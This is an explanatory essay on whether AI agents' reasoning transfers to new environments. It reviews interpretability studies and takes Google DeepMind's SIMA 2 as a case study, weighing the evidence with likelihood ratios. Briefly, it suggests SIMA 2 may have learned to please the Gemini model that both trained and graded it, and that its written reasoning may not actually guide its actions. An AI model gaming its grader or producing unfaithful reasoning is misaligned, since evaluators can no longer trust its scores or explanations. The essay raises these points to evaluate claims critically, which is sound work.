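| Trained model | Training | Starting model | Hybrid | Trained model's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Imitation | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
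| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11 per cent for models trained by imitation, but that seems to include QwQ. For the four models trained only by imitation, the average is 8.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while imitation adds new ones.

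The vectors matter, because replacing them with random vectors of the same size made the hybrid worse than the starting model for two of the reinforcement learning pairs. Choosing the category at random still closed 20 to 28 per cent of the gap, compared with about 77 per cent for the full method, so part of the benefit comes from intervening at the right moment, regardless of the kind of step.

But the trained model helps a good deal. It chooses the moments and the categories, and the researchers fitted the vectors to reproduce its next tokens. The hybrid shows that the starting model can carry out many of the steps when guided, not that it can solve the problems alone. The poor results for imitation are also ambiguous because, as Venhoff and colleagues point out, the search may have missed vectors that exist.

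If training in the shop teaches an agent mainly when to check, search or change its plan, how much it benefits in the kitchen will depend on whether it recognises the right moments there. Venhoff and colleagues tested only mathematics, and their categories lean towards it. A similar experiment with agents would take the vectors and the rule for choosing them from the shop, then use both to steer the starting model in the kitchen.

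### Looking for shared components

If a model has general reasoning skills, different tasks should use some of the same internal components, and disabling those components should hurt performance on all of these tasks. Some results fit this prediction. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity, that help models trained with reinforcement learning on several kinds of task. The overlap between tasks was sometimes above 80 per cent. All the tasks shared 50 features in one Qwen model and 16 in another. Removing such features lowered the trained models' scores, and strengthening them in the starting models raised scores.

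In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found much less sharing. They tested six models (24 to 123 billion parameters) on 46 short tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they compared pairs of nearly identical questions, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, to estimate how much each neuron mattered to the answer. They then disrupted the top 0.1 per cent of neurons and tested the model on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on tasks of the same type, but by only 2.5 points on other types.

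Shared wording within each type probably doesn't explain this, because GPT-2, which can represent the words but can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only the broad division between language and everything else. The result is evidence against a single mechanism for all reasoning, but not against transfer between related tasks, since arithmetic, logic and code shared many neurons. A shopping agent might still compare products using different neurons from those it needs to work out what a microwave does.

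The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Han and colleagues looked for neurons that determine which of two specific answers the model gives, while *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* selected features that training had affected. General habits, such as checking a result, could show up in the second search but not the first.

The amount of sharing also depends on which components researchers examine and how they measure it. Han and colleagues examined only neurons in the feed-forward layers. *RACE* (2026) reports that three kinds of task, including mathematics and programming, all shared about 26 per cent of the selected attention neurons but only 8.5 per cent of the selected feed-forward neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead found that feed-forward layers made up most of what two tasks shared, but it counted whole blocks of neurons, and two tasks can use the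 same block without using the same neurons. It also found that the shared portion changed with the method for choosing important components. A percentage of shared components is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method and how much sharing would be expected by chance.

Even a feature that many tasks share may respond to a text's style rather than its reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026) tested supposed reasoning features by inserting a few words associated with them into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the model and data. For the remaining features, they found other text without reasoning that activated them, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't.

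Disabling a feature doesn't fully answer this worry. If a feature produces phrases such as "let's check", removing it could lower the score because the model no longer writes the sentence that leads to a check. Testers should also see whether a feature stays active when the same reasoning appears in different words. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), the attention components linked to deduction followed the same pattern across three prompt formats. All three formats asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the test covers only modest changes in style.

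### Inside agents

Some evidence of this kind exists for agents, but it tells us little about transfer. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers used a *probe*, a simple model that learns to predict something from another model's internal activity, to recover a rough map of a grid world from GPT-OSS-20B before it had written any reasoning. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes probes for success in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, the simulated laboratory, and steers agents using the difference between successful and failed attempts.

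In the most detailed study, *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three models in WebShop and in a small grid where the agent sees only the neighbouring cells. They trained probes on the models' internal activity to predict which available action would lead to the best result. In the grid, the probe identified the best move while the agent chose a worse one in 34 to 58 per cent of situations, depending on the model. In WebShop, where the probe compared two products, the figure was 40 to 44 per cent. The agents therefore often failed to act on useful information that they represented internally.

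A probe can extract information that the model never uses, so Luo and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity. They learned how this activity normally changes when one action becomes better than another, then added that change during the task. Average results improved for all three models in both environments. The share of grids in which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached the goal rose from 14 to 30 per cent, and the 32-billion-parameter model's average reward in WebShop rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

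The models could be using two unrelated ways of judging actions, one in the grid and one in the shop, rather than a general ability. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate probe and intervention for each environment. They also read the activity in different places, at the end of the prompt in the grid and at the product names in the shop. To find out whether the ability is general, someone would have to fit one probe in the grid and use it unchanged in the shop.

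Environments can be compared more directly by looking at which weights change during training. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares an agent trained in the office software LibreOffice with agents trained in other programs. Between 35 and 45 per cent of the weights that changed substantially were the same ones, and the overlap was greatest in the language model's middle layers. The paper suggests that the agents learned shared skills, which would explain why training in one program also helped in others.

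Training in two subjects would change some of the same weights by chance. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), which compares reinforcement learning in different subjects, training changed about 30 per cent of the weights on average. Two random selections of that size would share 9 per cent of all weights and together cover 51 per cent, so the overlap expected by chance is 9/51, or 18 per cent. The real overlap was clearly higher, but the shared weights changed in only modestly similar directions. Some weights may also change more than others in almost any training, so a tester should include an agent trained with random rewards in the comparison.

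A stronger test would find the features that shop training strengthened, disable them while the agent works in the kitchen, and compare the drop in performance with the drop from disabling equally active features chosen at random. The tester would then repeat this in a kitchen with different commands and page layouts. If the features support a general skill, disabling them should remove much of the gain from shop training in both kitchens. If they only help the agent handle a familiar interface, the drop should be smaller in the second kitchen. Nobody seems to have published this test for agents.

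## Judge a published claim, with SIMA 2 as the example

Most people judging a claim about an agent can't train the agent or inspect its weights. They have an announcement and perhaps a technical report, and must work out which tests the developer ran and how much the results should change their minds. SIMA 2 is good practice because Google DeepMind makes a direct claim about the agent's reasoning and has published enough detail to check much of it.

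### How SIMA 2 works

SIMA 2 plays three-dimensional video games. A user types an instruction such as "Find a campfire", and the agent responds with key presses, mouse movements and sometimes text. Its only view of the game is the screen image, with no data from inside the game. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, calls playing in real time from the picture alone "hard mode".

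Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first SIMA as a general game-playing agent. It followed short instructions through the same kind of interface, but it couldn't write text, and its vocabulary was limited to the words in its gameplay data. SIMA 2 runs on Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, so it started with what Gemini had learned about language and images.

According to the *SIMA 2* technical report, training started with supervised fine-tuning. Most of the examples were recordings of people playing, paired with instructions and the keys the players pressed. The SIMA Team mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data so that the model would keep its other abilities. A smaller set, the "bridge data", also contained written reasoning, which Gemini Pro, a larger model, added to the recordings afterwards. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks that software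 could check.

All this training took place in three research simulators and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Goat Simulator 3 and Valheim. The team kept the following environments for testing.

| Held-out environment | What it is | How the team judged success |
|---|---|---|
| ASKA | A Viking survival game, in early access since June 2024 | Software read the text on the screen |
| MineDojo | 50 kinds of task in Minecraft, each with 15 different starting set-ups | Software read the game's internal data |
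| The Gunk | A story game about clearing slime with a suction tool | Researchers gave instructions and watched |
| Genie 3 worlds | Photorealistic scenes that another Google model generates as the agent moves | Researchers watched, and Gemini scored a later experiment |

### Scores against the first SIMA and against people

SIMA 2 completed 65 per cent of tasks in the training environments, compared with 31 per cent for the first SIMA and 71 per cent for people, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). It closed 34 of the 40 percentage points between the first SIMA and people who already knew the games. The size of the remaining gap depends on the time limits, which were as short as three seconds for some tasks, because people did better without them.

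In ASKA and MineDojo, SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by over 10 points. It completed 26 of the 50 kinds of MineDojo task, while its predecessor managed only two, collecting dirt and fighting spiders. But 26 out of 50 doesn't mean a success rate of 52 per cent. If one success in 15 attempts is enough to count a task as completed, the true rate could be as low as

26 / (50 × 15) = 3.5%

People who had never played these games completed about 32 per cent of 25 ASKA tasks and 19 per cent of 16 MineDojo tasks. The SIMA Team suggests that the agent is approaching this level, but warns against a direct comparison because people more often ran out of time, whereas the agent explored badly. The team counted only people's first attempts, because people learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, a tester should measure that speed of learning,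 which this comparison leaves out.

### Practice without human examples

The team did measure learning in a separate experiment. One Gemini model set tasks in ASKA, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its scored attempts. It first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list. After several rounds, it succeeded on all of them, and its average score passed that of people with hours of experience in the game.

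The Gemini scorer both trained the agent and graded it, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned how to get high scores from it. A second result doesn't have this weakness. The agent practised in ASKA on tasks that Gemini invented. Then, with researchers telling it what to do next, it built a shelter within an hour and got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2. This is good evidence that the agent can learn a new game without human examples, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because the agent had already trained in ASKA.

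The Genie 3 version of the experiment does test transfer. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and the team then tested it in natural scenes, with tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. Compared with the same agent before practice, it scored higher on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones. The gains on the natural tasks count as transfer because the agent had practised in city scenes.

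What transferred is less clear. Most of the tasks involved walking to something, and one model generated all the scenes, so SIMA 2 may simply have adapted to how Genie worlds respond to key presses. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents a successor to that model with more advanced physics, which might allow tests that need more than walking.

### What Google DeepMind claims

In its announcement of SIMA 2, Google DeepMind describes the Gemini model inside the agent as "a world-class reasoning engine". It calls SIMA 2's capacity to transfer learned concepts "foundational to achieving the kind of broad generalization seen in human cognition". In the technical report, the SIMA Team writes that the agent's internal reasoning lets it find the right actions "in entirely novel environments".

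That last sentence is the claim to test because it names both a cause (the reasoning) and a setting (new environments). The near-human scores can't support it because they come from the training games. The team also sometimes offers the rival explanation. For example, it attributes the MineDojo results to Gemini's "general world knowledge" and expected the same knowledge to help in the Genie worlds.

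### The claim against each test

| Test | Verdict | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Is the environment new to the model? | Partly done | Kept four environments out of the gameplay training, but not necessarily out of Gemini's |
| Do new names matter? | Partly done | Showed examples of reworded instructions, without scores |
| Do new rules matter? | Not done | |
| Does the success come from the agent alone? | Partly done | Scored the agent alone, but guided it through the longest runs |
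| Does switching off reasoning matter? | Not done | |
| How does the starting model do? | Partly done | Tested Gemini in the training environments only |
| Are the data or weights open? | Not done | Gave a small group of academics and game developers early access |

Minecraft is the weakest example of a new environment, because people have written so much about it. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents finished the game in October 2026 by defeating the Ender Dragon. It took them 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. Nobody gave them a plan, but many guides describe the route to the dragon, so the agents could have drawn much of their plan from stored knowledge. They ran on Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model than Flash-Lite, and controlled their players with code instead of a keyboard and mouse, so we can't tell from this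 result how much Flash-Lite knew about Minecraft, or how well it could use that knowledge through the screen.

ASKA is a better choice, but it had been on sale for 17 months when Google DeepMind announced SIMA 2, and the team doesn't give Flash-Lite's training cut-off. ASKA also resembles Valheim, another survival game about Vikings in which players gather wood, make tools and build. Its menus and graphics are new to SIMA 2, but much of what a player has to do is familiar. The Genie scenes can't have been in any training data, although streets and forests certainly were.

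Some of the demonstrations change how an instruction refers to things. When a user asked for the house "colored like a ripe tomato", SIMA 2 wrote that this meant the red house and went there. It also follows instructions in emoji, and in languages that its gameplay data didn't contain. These examples show that Gemini's understanding of language survived the training and can direct the agent's actions, but they don't test how the agent would cope if the game itself worked differently.

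In The Gunk, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, but the researchers told it what to do along the way, so much of the plan came from them. The agent did work out one control for itself, concluding from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen that it had to hold down the left mouse button. That could be an inference about an unfamiliar tool or a habit from other games with similar prompts.

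The missing reasoning test matters most because the claim is about reasoning. On its way to a campfire in ASKA, SIMA 2 wrote, "That might be a campfire. I'll go check it out." This text may not have guided the action, though it reads as if it did. In the bridge data, Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning after a player had acted, to fit what the player did. Training on such examples could teach a model to describe its next move without using the description to choose it. Reinforcement learning may have corrected this by rewarding useful reasoning, but only a test with the reasoning text removed or replaced would show whether it did.

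Without gameplay training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2 per cent of the software-checked tasks in the training environments, and Gemini Pro 7.0 per cent, even after the team had worked hard on the prompts. The training clearly taught SIMA 2 a great deal, but much of that may have been how to steer with a mouse and keyboard, which would help in ASKA whatever else the agent had learned. The training also made the model worse at reasoning in text. Its scores were lower than the original Gemini model's by 15.4 per cent in competition mathematics, 19.5 per cent in graduate-level science and 8.4 per cent in programming. The team considers these losses modest, and SIMA 2 may still reason well enough for its games, but its better play can't come from better general reasoning.

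### A robot with thinking switched on and off

Google DeepMind has run the missing test on a robot. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) compares one robot model with its "thinking" mode on and off. When the mode is on, the model writes its next step, such as "pick up the yellow tennis ball", and sometimes the motions involved, before it moves. The weights are the same in both modes, and the team alternated between them on the same robot so that differences in lighting or equipment would affect both.

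Thinking brought "a sizable improvement" in progress score on long tasks such as sorting clothes by colour. This score gives partial credit. When hanging up a hat, for example, the robot earns 0.5 for grasping the hat and 1 for getting it onto the hook.

The team also tested the thinking robot model on eight harder tasks, some of which required a web search, and compared it with systems in which a separate model did the planning.

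| Set-up | Progress score | Failed steps | Failures due to planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot model alone, thinking on | Up to 44% | | |
| Planned by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little more than half the next row's score on the more complex tasks | 44.5% | 25.5% |
| Planned by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Often near 80% | 22% | 9% |

Better planning accounts for 16.5 of the 22.5 points by which the failure rate fell. Failed movements also fell from 13 to 9 per cent, although the same model moved the robot in both systems. Clearer instructions may have made the movements easier. These figures measure the value of a better planner. They can't be used to estimate the effect of turning thinking on, because the specialised planner was trained differently from Gemini 2.5 Flash and both planning systems contain an extra model.

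*Guide, Think, Act* (2026) describes a finer test in simulation that removed one part of a robot model's written reasoning at a time. The score fell most without the part about what the robot sees and least without the part about how it should move. This suggests that the content of the text matters, not just the extra computation.

The robot results make it more believable that reasoning helps a Gemini-based agent act. They are much weaker evidence that reasoning explains success in *new* environments, because the on-and-off test doesn't compare reasoning's effect on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. SIMA 2 also has to react faster than a robot sorting clothes, so it has less time to write out its reasoning.

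Google DeepMind has since released two more generations of robot models, which Carolina Parada introduces in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). SIMA 2 doesn't seem to have a successor yet. The company's website still featured it among its research breakthroughs in November 2026.

### Combining the results

A reader who wants to add all this up can give each result a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the result is under one account than under the other:

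likelihood ratio = P(result, if reasoning explains the success) / P(result, if stored knowledge does)

Here "reasoning" is the account that a general procedure for working things out explains a good part of SIMA 2's success in new games. "Stored knowledge" is the account that facts, routines and familiar controls explain nearly all of it. A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither account. Multiplying the starting odds by each ratio in turn gives the new odds.

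All the probabilities below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones.

| Result | If reasoning | If stored knowledge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes 26 kinds of task in Minecraft | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Clearly beats the first SIMA in ASKA | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Practice in Genie cities helps in natural scenes | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
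| Thinking helps a related robot model | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 |

For someone who starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, the new odds are

1 × 1.0 × 1.6 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 2.88

which is a probability of 2.88 / 3.88, or 74 per cent. The Minecraft result is impressive but changes nothing, because both accounts predict it. The Gunk isn't in the table because the researchers chose which game to show and guided the agent through it, so a good demonstration was likely on either account.

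But multiplying like this assumes that the results are independent, and they aren't. ASKA and the Genie worlds test the same agent through the same controls. If SIMA 2 did well in ASKA only because it steers well, it would probably improve in the natural scenes for the same reason. The second ratio therefore has to take the first result as given. Suppose that, after the success in ASKA, the Genie result has a probability of 0.8 under reasoning and 0.7 under stored knowledge. Its ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.14:

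1 × 1.0 × 1.6 × 1.14 × 1.2 = 2.19

The probability is now 69 per cent. The mistake can be much larger. A reader who treated ten successful ASKA tasks as independent results, each with a ratio of 1.6, would get odds of 110 to 1 from a single game.

The conclusion also depends on the starting belief. Someone who was 20 per cent confident in the reasoning account should end up at about 35 per cent on the same evidence. The ratios measure how far the evidence should move people, so those who started with different beliefs may still disagree afterwards.

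Likelihood ratios can also be used to decide which experiment is worth running. Suppose the team switched off SIMA 2's reasoning and its score fell further in ASKA than in Valheim. If that outcome has a probability of 0.7 under the reasoning explanation and 0.2 under the stored-knowledge explanation, the ratio is 3.5, and the undecided reader's confidence in reasoning would rise from 69 to 88 per cent. If the score didn't fall further in ASKA, the ratio would be 0.3/0.8, and the reader's confidence would drop from 69 to 45 per cent. Either outcome would change the reader's confidence more than the robot result or the Genie result does.

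### Three experiments that would make the claim convincing

The first is the reasoning test, in which the team would run SIMA 2 in Valheim and ASKA with its reasoning on, with its reasoning off, and with its reasoning replaced by text from an unrelated moment. The game should pause while the agent writes, so that reasoning uses no game time. If the claim is right, the agent should do worse in both games without its own reasoning, and the drop should be larger in ASKA.

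The second is a better baseline. The team would train a copy of Flash-Lite only to carry out simple commands, such as "turn left" and "open the map", then test it in ASKA and MineDojo alongside the original Flash-Lite and SIMA 2. If the copy did as well as SIMA 2, Gemini's existing abilities and some practice with the controls would be enough to explain SIMA 2's success, and there would be little support for the idea that it carries concepts such as "mining" from one game to another. If SIMA 2 did clearly better, that would mean it had learned something more from its games.

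The third is an altered Minecraft, which people can modify easily. The team would make four versions, as with the simulated kitchen, by changing the items' names and pictures, the rules about which tool or ingredient does what, both or neither. The instructions would again state every rule. If the team could adapt 20 of the 26 kinds of task that SIMA 2 already completes, and ran each one 15 times per version with reasoning on and off, it would need

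20 × 15 × 4 × 2 = 2,400 attempts

Software can already score these tasks, so the test would mainly require computer time. The most convincing result would be for the agent to follow the new rules when it can reason and revert to ordinary Minecraft recipes when it can't. If it used the ordinary recipes either way, its success in Minecraft would seem to come from stored knowledge, even if its commentary sounded sensible.
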